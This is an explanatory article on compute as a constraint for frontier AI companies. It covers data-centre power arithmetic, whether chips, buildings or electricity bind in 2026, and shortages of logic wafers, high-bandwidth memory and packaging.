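# Compute and electricity as limits on frontier AI, and how companies rent computing capacity from one another

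## What a frontier AI company needs: chips, data centres and electricity

Frontier AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable AI models. Their main material input is compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run those models. Compute comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Accelerators need data centres to house and cool them, and data centres need electricity. A company gains compute only when it has all three, and in 2026 the supply of each is tight. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and use, describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

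### One accelerator, from factory to rack

Training or running a large AI model mostly involves multiplying and adding huge tables of numbers. Accelerators are chips that do thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The most widely used are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), named for their original use in video game graphics. Google and Amazon have their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium.

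A contract manufacturer makes Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs and joins each one to stacks of fast memory. A server maker then mounts the GPU on a board beside another GPU and an ordinary processor, fixes a metal cooling plate on top, and slides the board into a rack. The standard Nvidia rack of this generation, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, with a footprint of about half a square metre. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, the processors in that cabinet use more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes. A rack in a conventional data centre commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. The GPUs are packed closely together because they constantly pass data to one another, and short connections make that fast. This density also makes the rack awkward to house, because it can weigh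 more than a pick-up truck and needs so much power in a small space. The IEA expects the power density of AI servers, which rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, to rise another fourfold by 2027.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and at this density fans cannot remove it. A liquid coolant flows through the plates on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. Equipment outside the building then releases the heat, either by evaporating water in a cooling tower or by blowing outside air over refrigerator coils, which uses much less water. Electricity arrives at a substation, which lowers its voltage from that of the transmission line. Rows of generators, usually diesel, provide backup power during outages; the plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them. This outdoor equipment is so large that Epoch AI's researchers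 use it to identify AI data centres in satellite images, as the organisation's *Methodology* explains.

Epoch assumes in its estimates that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. This can only hold where the building, cooling and power are ready when the chips arrive.

### Training, experiments and serving

The GPU's first job will be one of three kinds. One is training, in which a large group of accelerators processes a vast amount of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. Training a recent frontier model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, and the final training of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

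Before and alongside the final training run, developers carry out research experiments, which include small trial models, tests of new methods and runs that fail. These experiments get less attention than training but take more compute. Ostrovsky reports estimates for three developers (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai) in which the final training run made up less than a quarter of research and development compute. The sample is small and includes only one of the largest American developers. Still, the finding matters for arguments about shortages, because the size of a developer's biggest training run is a poor guide to how much compute it needs.

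Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Total energy use grows with the number of users, which for ChatGPT alone was roughly a billion a week in June 2026, and with the energy needed for each use, which is also rising. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now improve answers by letting a model do more computation in intermediate steps before it replies. Reasoning, video generation and long tasks by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply, according to the IEA.

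The three uses make somewhat different demands on a site. A big training run needs very many chips on a fast network, ideally in one place. Serving can happen almost anywhere, because distance adds little delay. In Epoch's worked example, a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while the model takes about ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. The same accelerators can do all three jobs, but not at the same time, so a developer short of compute has to choose between earning revenue now and building a better model later.

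### From chips to megawatts

Companies announce data centres in gigawatts and chip purchases in units, so comparing the two takes a conversion:

facility power = number of accelerators × power per accelerator × server and network overhead × PUE

Power per accelerator is the maker's rated maximum. The server and network overhead covers the other computing equipment each accelerator needs, such as ordinary processors, memory, switches and storage. Epoch uses a factor of 1.74, derived from the specifications of the GB200 NVL72. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power of the whole facility divided by the power of its computing equipment (its "IT power"). A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no power went to cooling, lighting or electrical losses.

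PUE is usually reported as an average over a year, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Someone sizing a grid connection needs the peak PUE, which is higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. He (2025), in *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure*, points out that PUE omits the behaviour of the workload, so a data centre could have a very good PUE even if its GPUs were idle.

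A site that draws one gigawatt in total could run about 400,000 Blackwell GPUs in GB200 racks, at 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. This assumes each GPU is rated at 1,200 watts. Multiplying that rating by 1.74 gives about 2.1 kilowatts of computing equipment per GPU, and multiplying again by a PUE of 1.2 gives the 2.5 kilowatts of total site power.

Every number in that calculation except the gigawatt itself is an assumption. With a PUE of 1.4, the site holds about 342,000 GPUs. If the announced gigawatt covers only IT power and not cooling, as in some published figures, the site holds about 479,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* independently reaches a similar result, fitting 2,154 of these racks into a 400-megawatt site, or roughly 390,000 GPUs per gigawatt. The agreement is partly luck, since ChinaTalk assumes more power per rack but a lower PUE, and these differences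 push the result in opposite directions.

The chip generation changes the answer more than the PUE does. Nvidia's older H100 draws 700 watts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million H100 equivalent AI GPUs*. The table applies the same overhead of 1.74 to both chips, which is a simplification for the H100. Its last row converts the chips into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack counts as about 2.5 H100s.

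| One-gigawatt site | H100 | Blackwell GPU (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed power per chip | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Facility power per chip, PUE 1.2 | 1.5 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Chips on the site, PUE 1.2 | 684,000 | 399,000 |
| Chips on the site, PUE 1.4 | 586,000 | 342,000 |
| H100 equivalents, PUE 1.2 | 684,000 | about 1,000,000 |

So the newer site has about 40% fewer chips and about 50% more compute. How much AI work a gigawatt supports depends on the chips it powers. The same trend appears across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that the record-holding sites get about 1.4 times as much compute from each megawatt as they did a year earlier.

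Ostrovsky writes that less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips. The Japanese bank MUFG states in its *Chart of the Day* (2026) that sites built for Nvidia's coming Rubin generation use more than 90% of their power for computing, compared with about 60% historically. Both can be right, because MUFG counts the whole server and Ostrovsky counts only the accelerator. For a modern site with a PUE of 1.2, the formula with Epoch's factors gives about 48% of the power to the accelerators, 35% to the rest of the computing equipment and 17% to cooling and losses, which is the only share that better cooling can reduce.

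The same arithmetic can estimate the power needed for contracts that specify a number of chips. In June 2026, Google agreed to rent roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which would need about 275 to 320 megawatts if they were GB200-type GPUs. Aigazine's *xAI data center needs 1GW of power* is a weak source, but it gives a plausible figure of around 300 megawatts for the same number of later GB300-type GPUs.

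### The present scale

The largest AI data centre now operating, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has just passed one gigawatt of IT power. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts its IT power at about 1,037 megawatts. If cooling and other overhead added 20 per cent (a PUE of 1.2), the site would need about 1,240 megawatts in total. The next largest by IT power are SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

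The order of the first two, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, is uncertain because they differ by less than 10%, and Epoch expects an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Epoch infers most of these values from visible cooling equipment or chip counts. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, as Epoch also reported in November. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's, so a megawatt provides a different amount of compute at each site.

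Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold worldwide through the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the capacity of all data centres, most of which have little to do with frontier AI, at about 120 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The capacity of 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks by satellite rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years.

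A site's capacity is the most power it can draw, while the energy it uses over a year is measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh). Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.8 TWh. The IEA estimated that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, and 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* compares this 17% rise with 3% growth in overall electricity demand. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%.

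Using 485 TWh in a year means an average draw of about 55 gigawatts, less than half of the 120 gigawatts of capacity. Some of the gap comes from comparing 2025 consumption with a 2026 count of buildings. The rest is normal, because operators fill new halls gradually and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first, and chips seldom run at their rated maximum. Reports that multiply announced gigawatts by the hours in a year therefore overstate the electricity used. One forecast that Brookings repeats had data centres approaching 1,050 TWh by 2026, whereas the IEA's central projection does not reach 950 TWh until 2030.

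Data centres used about 1.5% of the 32,402 TWh of electricity that the world generated in 2025, a total given in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) stresses that this demand is concentrated in particular places. A developer with racks waiting for power needs a gigawatt at one substation, and a small global share doesn't mean that much power is available there.

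### The kinds of company

Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators but generally have other companies manufacture them. Hyperscalers run very large cloud data centres. The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had $413 billion in capital expenditure in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). Of these, Meta builds mainly for its own use. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. AI developers make the models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading developers without hyperscale data centres of their own, rent most of the computing capacity they use.

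Several companies fill more than one of these roles. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops frontier models, so it can supply itself, sell to a rival developer, or do both. The company that owns a data centre may also not be the one using it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes the same point about countries, since customers can use a cluster remotely from anywhere. In Epoch AI's table of large sites, Oracle owns the Abilene data centre and OpenAI uses it. CoreWeave owns a site called Helios that Microsoft uses, so even a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud. Meta both owns and uses its Prometheus site.

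xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 122 days and trained Grok 4 there to compete with other frontier developers. Epoch now lists one of those developers, Anthropic, as the data centre's user.

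## How to tell which input is the binding one

AI companies rent computing capacity from one another partly because they run short of different things. In 2026, executives, analysts and suppliers have named chips, buildings or electricity as "the bottleneck", often referring to different companies or years.

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output now, so that more of it alone would raise output. Economists have used the idea to advise poor countries on which of many reforms to try first. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argued that a government should tackle the obstacle whose removal would add most to growth, which need not be the largest obstacle. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would do almost nothing if firms saw little worth investing in. Similarly, electricity may be the slowest and most expensive input for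 a data centre to get, but more of it adds nothing if the chips haven't arrived.

### The smallest input sets the total

When inputs cannot replace one another, the scarcest one sets the total:

usable capacity = min(chips, building space, power)

Here "min" means the smallest of the three, each measured in megawatts of facility power, counting 2.5 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU. Building space is the load the halls can house and cool, and power is what the grid connection and any on-site generators can deliver. "Chips" means finished accelerators, so a shortage of the memory inside them counts as a shortage of chips.

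The shadow price of an input is the gain from one more unit of it, with other inputs held fixed. When the scarcest input sets usable capacity, another megawatt of that input adds a megawatt of capacity. Another megawatt of an input in surplus adds nothing, so its shadow price is zero, however much the company paid for it.

A hypothetical company has enough chips for 1.2 gigawatts, buildings for 1.0 and power for 0.8. The table shows what happens as it adds power and then buildings.

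| Step | Chips (GW) | Buildings (GW) | Power (GW) | Usable (GW) | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Power |
| Add 0.1 GW of power | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Power |
| Add 0.4 GW more power | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Buildings |
| Add 0.3 GW of buildings | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | Chips |

At the start, 0.4 gigawatts of chips (about 160,000 Blackwell GPUs) sit unused, and ordering more would only increase that surplus. The first 0.1 gigawatts of additional power adds 0.1 gigawatts of usable capacity. The next 0.4 gigawatts of power adds only 0.1, because the buildings are then full. New buildings raise usable capacity until all the chips are in use, at 1.2 gigawatts.

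If the company had stopped buying power at exactly 1.0 gigawatt, power and buildings would have limited it equally, and adding more of only one would have gained it nothing. Companies try to make their inputs arrive together, so many of them are probably close to such a tie, with no single bottleneck.

A larger target also makes the binding input harder to identify. If the invented company wanted two gigawatts, it would be short of all three inputs. According to Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, named power, land and supply chains together when he spoke about capacity in February 2026. That list reasonably describes what Alphabet must buy over several years, but it doesn't identify what limits the company this month.

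### Four signs of a shortage, and how they mislead

Outsiders rarely see a company's inventory, so they have to infer shadow prices from what companies do. Development economists look for four signals: the input's price is high, investment rises when the shortage eases, firms try to get round the shortage, and firms that need little of the input do better than those that need a lot. The last is nicknamed "camels and hippos", because camels do better than hippos in a dry place. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) proposed these signals, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) later applied them to skills. For compute, four more specific signs are useful: idle inputs, prices far above production cost, waiting lists and large premiums for speed.

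The most direct evidence that an input is binding is that other inputs sit idle for lack of it. In October 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to power and cool them. Much of the coverage was less tentative, though TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* kept his "may". If Microsoft did have those idle chips, chips were not its constraint. But a warm shell requires both a building and power, so his remark doesn't show which of the two was short. Some idle stock is also normal. If chips go into use about three months after sale, as Epoch AI assumes, about three months' worth of sales is always waiting to be used.

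Prices far above production cost can reflect scarcity, but a seller with few competitors, such as Nvidia, can charge them even when it has plenty of stock. Revenue is a worse guide because it rises with the quantity sold as well as the price. The memory maker Micron almost quadrupled its revenue on AI demand (Wheatley, 2026, *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand for memory*), but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from higher prices. Prices can also stay low in a severe shortage. Santos and Hani warn that where governments subsidise electricity or the supply keeps failing, the tariff is a poor measure of how scarce power is. A data centre's tariff can also mislead if it covers only the energy and the grid connection is what's scarce.

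Land prices are a better measure of what a power connection is worth, though they need adjusting too. Ian Nieboer, an analyst at the energy research company Enverus, puts raw land at $75,000 an acre and land with a live power supply at $1.67 million an acre (Nieboer, in *The Goal*). Only 5% of the parcels that enter the approval process get a live supply, so a developer would have to buy an average of 20 acres, for $1.5 million, to end up with one powered acre. Developers can resell the failed parcels, which lowers the true cost, but some of the premium still compensates them for the risk of not getting power.

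When sellers don't raise prices enough to match demand to supply, customers wait. Safra Catz of Oracle said in March 2025 that her company was turning customers away or scheduling them for later. In July 2026 Microsoft was deciding how to divide its compute between cloud customers and its own products, according to The Next Web. Such rationing shows that running capacity is short, but any of the three inputs could be the cause. Waiting lists also exaggerate demand when joining is cheap, because a developer can apply in several places for one project. Texas charged $50,000 a megawatt in a round of grid applications called Batch Zero and kept 80% if the applicant withdrew, Nieboer reports. Withdrawing a one-gigawatt request would cost $40 million, so those requests are better evidence of real projects.

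Large premiums for speed are easier to understand when compared with the revenue lost to a month's delay. Google's agreement with SpaceX is worth $920 million a month for chips that would draw roughly 300 megawatts, or about $3 million per megawatt per month. Nieboer expects the capital cost of large gas turbines to reach about $2.4 million per megawatt by 2027. A company with chips and data halls ready could therefore earn more revenue by starting one month earlier than the turbine costs to buy, so paying double for a faster generator could be sensible. Because the premium buys time, it is evidence of an urgent shortage but only weak evidence of a lasting one. Some premiums are for sites that will open years from now, and these reflect what buyers expect to be scarce then.

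Efforts to get around a shortage are harder to interpret, because one fix can save several inputs at once. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes scarce hardware as a "hard cap" on the number of requests a company can serve. The researchers roughly halved the GPUs needed for one peak hour of real traffic by sending short and long requests to separate groups of machines. Better software can therefore partly replace chips, which the formula ignores. But half the GPUs also need half the power and floor space, so the saving would help whichever input was short.

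### Different companies, places and months

Nadella was talking about Microsoft, but Notebookcheck reported his remark as confirmation that "the GPU shortage is over". Eight months earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was out of GPUs. Both men could have been right about their own companies.

Microsoft's position may have changed since then. Its capital spending in the quarter to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, below the $50 billion it had planned, because companies that rent GPUs to it delivered capacity late, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. About 75% of the spending went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier. That increase is consistent with Microsoft now having more finished buildings to fill, although higher chip and memory prices would also raise the share. The report doesn't establish whether the late suppliers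 were waiting for chips, data halls or power.

The binding input also depends on location. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter limits in the United States, while Gulf states are using energy and capital to attract developers. An extra power station could be worth a great deal in Virginia but nothing in a country with spare power and no chips.

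Industry totals can hide these mismatches. Suppose two companies both have plenty of buildings. One has chips for 1.0 gigawatt and power for 0.6, and the other has chips for 0.6 and power for 1.0. Together they have enough chips and power for 1.6 gigawatts, but separately they can run only 1.2. If the company with spare power houses the other's spare chips, they can run all 1.6. Renting between companies can therefore add usable compute even when the supply of every input is fixed.

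### A delay or a lasting limit

A delay ends when something already on order arrives, while a long-run limit remains even after suppliers have had time to expand. If the invented company got its full 1.0 gigawatt of power two years late, it would be short 0.2 gigawatts for those two years and then have the capacity it had planned.

In a growing industry, whether waits are getting longer matters more than how long they are, because a steady wait only postpones growth while a lengthening one slows it. If orders double every year and each takes three years to fill, deliveries also double every year, three years behind the orders. But if each year's orders take six months longer to fill than the previous year's, successive batches arrive eighteen months apart, so deliveries double only every eighteen months.

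Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?* presents electricity as the limit that has replaced computing, but the academics it interviewed made a narrower claim. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School said that reliable capacity at the right place and time was in short supply, rather than energy overall. The research company Gartner expects that access to power, rather than chips, may be the limit by 2030, according to Amir (2026), in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*. That forecast could be right even if chips are the scarcer input in 2026.

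### Has power replaced chips as the constraint?

If power now limited the industry as a whole, unused GPUs would be piling up at many companies, and an extra one would be worth nothing to most buyers. Customers would be postponing orders, and chip prices would be falling. Owners of data halls with power would be replacing old GPUs quickly, because newer ones do more computing per megawatt. If chips were the limit, some data halls with power would be partly empty, and old GPUs would stay in use and keep their rental value.

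Nieboer made several of these checks and concluded that chips are the binding input today. If power were the constraint, he would expect to see GPUs sitting unused in warehouses, and he has seen none. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory have sold their whole 2026 allocation. Customers are renewing contracts for old GPUs at higher prices than in the original contracts.

Old GPUs need a lot of power for the work they do, yet they remain in demand where power is supposedly short. This counts against a simple power shortage, but it is weaker evidence that chips are the problem. The rent on a GPU covers the chip, its building and its electricity together, so it doesn't show which of them is scarce. Some owners may also keep old GPUs because their halls were built for conventional racks and can't take the much denser new ones without major work. And companies don't publish counts of unplugged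 chips, so chips with nowhere to be plugged in would be easy to miss.

The full order books are stronger evidence of a chip shortage. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so few buyers would keep ordering more than they expected to plug in, although some may order early to secure a place in the queue. On this evidence, chips are probably the more general constraint in 2026, while power or buildings bind at particular companies and sites. Nieboer expects chip supply to ease as factories expand, and usable power to become harder to deliver, which would shift the constraint again.

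Many of the people who call power the bottleneck sell power equipment or recommend shares in it. ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints* reports that in June 2026 Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells for on-site generation, called access to power the biggest constraint on data centre growth. Bloom's findings draw on data centre developers, who often provide the site and leave the tenant to find the chips, so power would be a major concern for them in any case. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, says the bottleneck is "power, not chips" while promoting shares in a maker of backup power systems. It also states that Nvidia sells every advanced chip it can make, which is hard to reconcile with a general surplus of chips. A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but the prices buyers pay and the capacity they leave idle are better evidence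 than sellers' statements.

Money is outside the formula because it buys all three inputs, but it could become the limit even if their supply didn't change. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* reports that Musk said in October 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. His company SpaceX competes with such firms to rent out compute. Investors have also grown warier of the largest spenders. The Standard's *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines in AI spending* reports that Alphabet's shares fell nearly 10% in after-hours trading when it reported a quarterly cash burn of $9.07 billion. Hausmann and Tapia caution that a shortage of finance is often harder to disprove than to prove, and that it has often received more attention than it deserved. If money were already limiting the whole industry,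 chipmakers would have unsold stock and the largest buyers would be cutting their plans. Alphabet still expects its capital spending to pass $300 billion in 2027, so a shortage of money is more likely to limit smaller companies that depend on debt first.

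## Why AI chips are scarce: logic, memory and packaging

Chips are probably the more general constraint on AI compute in 2026, and each accelerator is an assembly of parts that are themselves scarce. It needs processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, which the industry calls logic. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. It also needs advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins the two. None of these can replace another, so the rule for data centres applies to chips as well:

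finished accelerators = min(logic, HBM, packaging)

Accelerator output is limited by whichever of logic, memory and packaging has enough supply to complete the fewest accelerators. Since 2024, that limit has shifted from packaging to memory, and it may shift to logic next.

### Processor wafers

A factory prints many copies of a processor onto a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon, and cuts it into dies. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. Names such as 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre refer to generations of the manufacturing process, and lower numbers are newer. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a process in the 5-nanometre family, while Google's seventh-generation TPU uses 3-nanometre dies.

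Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which manufactures chips that other companies design, has about 90% of world capacity at these generations, according to the estimate Epoch AI uses. The finest patterns require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Expanding an existing process takes less time because it has already been developed. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October call, reports that the company will build another 3-nanometre factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan and start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement.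 TSMC usually stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, so this expansion is an exception. It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, which avoids the wait for a new building.

AI accelerators from the four leading American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. The factories were busy, but an AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker.

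That option is becoming more limited. Nvidia's coming Rubin generation uses the 3-nanometre process, which has less capacity than the 5-nanometre process. Epoch AI estimates the world produced about 445,000 3-nanometre wafers and 640,000 5-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If all the accelerators in that 11% had needed 3-nanometre wafers, they would have taken about 27% of the 3-nanometre supply, even without any growth in demand. AI also increases demand for chips outside that 11%. TSMC says AI agents need more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside accelerators, and almost all CPU designers are its customers.

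In October, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. He couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their requests while TSMC expands (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips, the type used for a computer's working memory. Three companies make essentially all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. It isn't clear which company leads. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) cites an estimate by the brokerage Nomura that SK Hynix has almost half the market. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) cites another brokerage's estimate that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

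Demand for HBM has grown because companies are buying more accelerators and each one contains more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and the newer B300 has 288. Micron valued the whole HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic stayed near 13–14%.

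SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, to reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and it plans to start up the first factory of a new complex at Yongin in 2027. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), its managers told investors that more factories do not necessarily mean more supply, because HBM takes more manufacturing resources than simpler memory and finer processes no longer raise output as much as they once did.

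Some buyers are looking for ways to stretch the limited supply of memory. They may move from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight, so that 96 chips would make twelve stacks instead of eight. SK Hynix described this as a way for customers to build more accelerators, and it expects the larger capacity of each new chip to make up for much of the memory lost from each stack. If buyers accept shorter stacks to get more accelerators, that is better evidence of a shortage than a supplier's description of strong demand.

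### Packaging and racks

TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon. That layer carries the dense wiring they need to exchange data quickly. Almost all high-end accelerators use CoWoS.

Packaging capacity has grown quickly. Analysts' estimates compiled by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 projected for the end of 2026. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) also projected 100,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity would grow about sevenfold in three years. The yearly growth rate is falling, though, from about 160% in 2024 to 87% in 2025 and a projected 43% in 2026.

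The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025, but their share later fell to 80–85% as capacity grew. Packaging was still scarce in July 2026, according to an AI-translated summary of TSMC's investor call in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). According to the summary, management said competing packaging suppliers would help TSMC's wafer business. This makes sense if some customers would buy more wafers but can't get enough packaging to turn them into accelerators.

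Shortages of other parts can still delay server makers, such as Foxconn and Quanta, that build the finished accelerators into racks. On TSMC's October call, the analyst Laura Chen said lasers for networking equipment were in tight supply. Epoch AI's component estimates exclude servers, networking and cooling, so they can't be used to show how often shortages of such parts delay racks.

Accelerators are typically sold about ten weeks after their logic wafers are finished and about eight weeks after packaging begins. Epoch AI assumes that another three months pass before they are used, which makes about five months from finished wafer to running accelerator. A new wafer factory therefore adds nothing to usable compute for several months after it opens.

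### What the 90% and 12% figures show

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks. Epoch inferred how many chips each company had sold, mostly from revenue and average prices. It multiplied those numbers by the logic, memory and packaging each chip requires, then compared the results with estimates of world supply. Because many of the inputs were uncertain, it repeated the calculation with values drawn from plausible ranges.

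Epoch's May 2026 update gave slightly different shares: 80–85% of packaging after TSMC's expansion, nearly all of the HBM supply in the second half of 2025, and about 11% of logic.

Buyers who already take 90% of an input can buy only about 11% more before they have to wait for new capacity. Buyers who take 12% could in principle buy eight times as much if they outbid everyone else. Shortages of HBM and packaging therefore limited AI chip production more than a shortage of logic did, even though TSMC's logic factories were also busy.

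But a high share doesn't prove that an input is scarce. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packaging almost exclusively for AI chips, so AI chip designers would take nearly all of both even during a glut. Epoch measures HBM supply by sales, so its figure excludes any unsold memory. The designers' share of HBM also rose partly because American export controls removed Chinese buyers from the market.

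Customers' behavior is better evidence of a memory shortage. Large customers have bought up the HBM makers' output in advance and have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. Epoch expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027 and logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years.

### How few suppliers there are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration along the AI supply chain with market data as of July 2026. He uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. To calculate it, one squares each supplier's percentage share of the market and adds the results:

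HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a market with one supplier scores 10,000. Akimitsu gives high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a score of 4,174 and puts the largest supplier's share at about 57%. American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would produce the HBM score exactly (3,249 + 484 + 441). A market with 2.4 equal-sized suppliers would have the same score (10,000 ÷ 4,174 ≈ 2.4).

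| Market | Leading supplier's share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | top three together, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three together, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |

Akimitsu gives no firm-level concentration score for advanced logic. He reports that 92% of leading-edge manufacturing is in Taiwan, but his source is from 2021. If TSMC has 90% of advanced logic, as Epoch assumes, that market also scores at least 8,100. The HBM score may have fallen if Samsung has caught up with SK Hynix, but it can't fall below 3,333 with only three suppliers.

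These scores show how many companies a buyer could turn to, but supply can be short or ample at any score. EUV machines have the highest score in the table, yet in July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it plans with equipment suppliers well in advance. By October it was describing equipment supply as tight.

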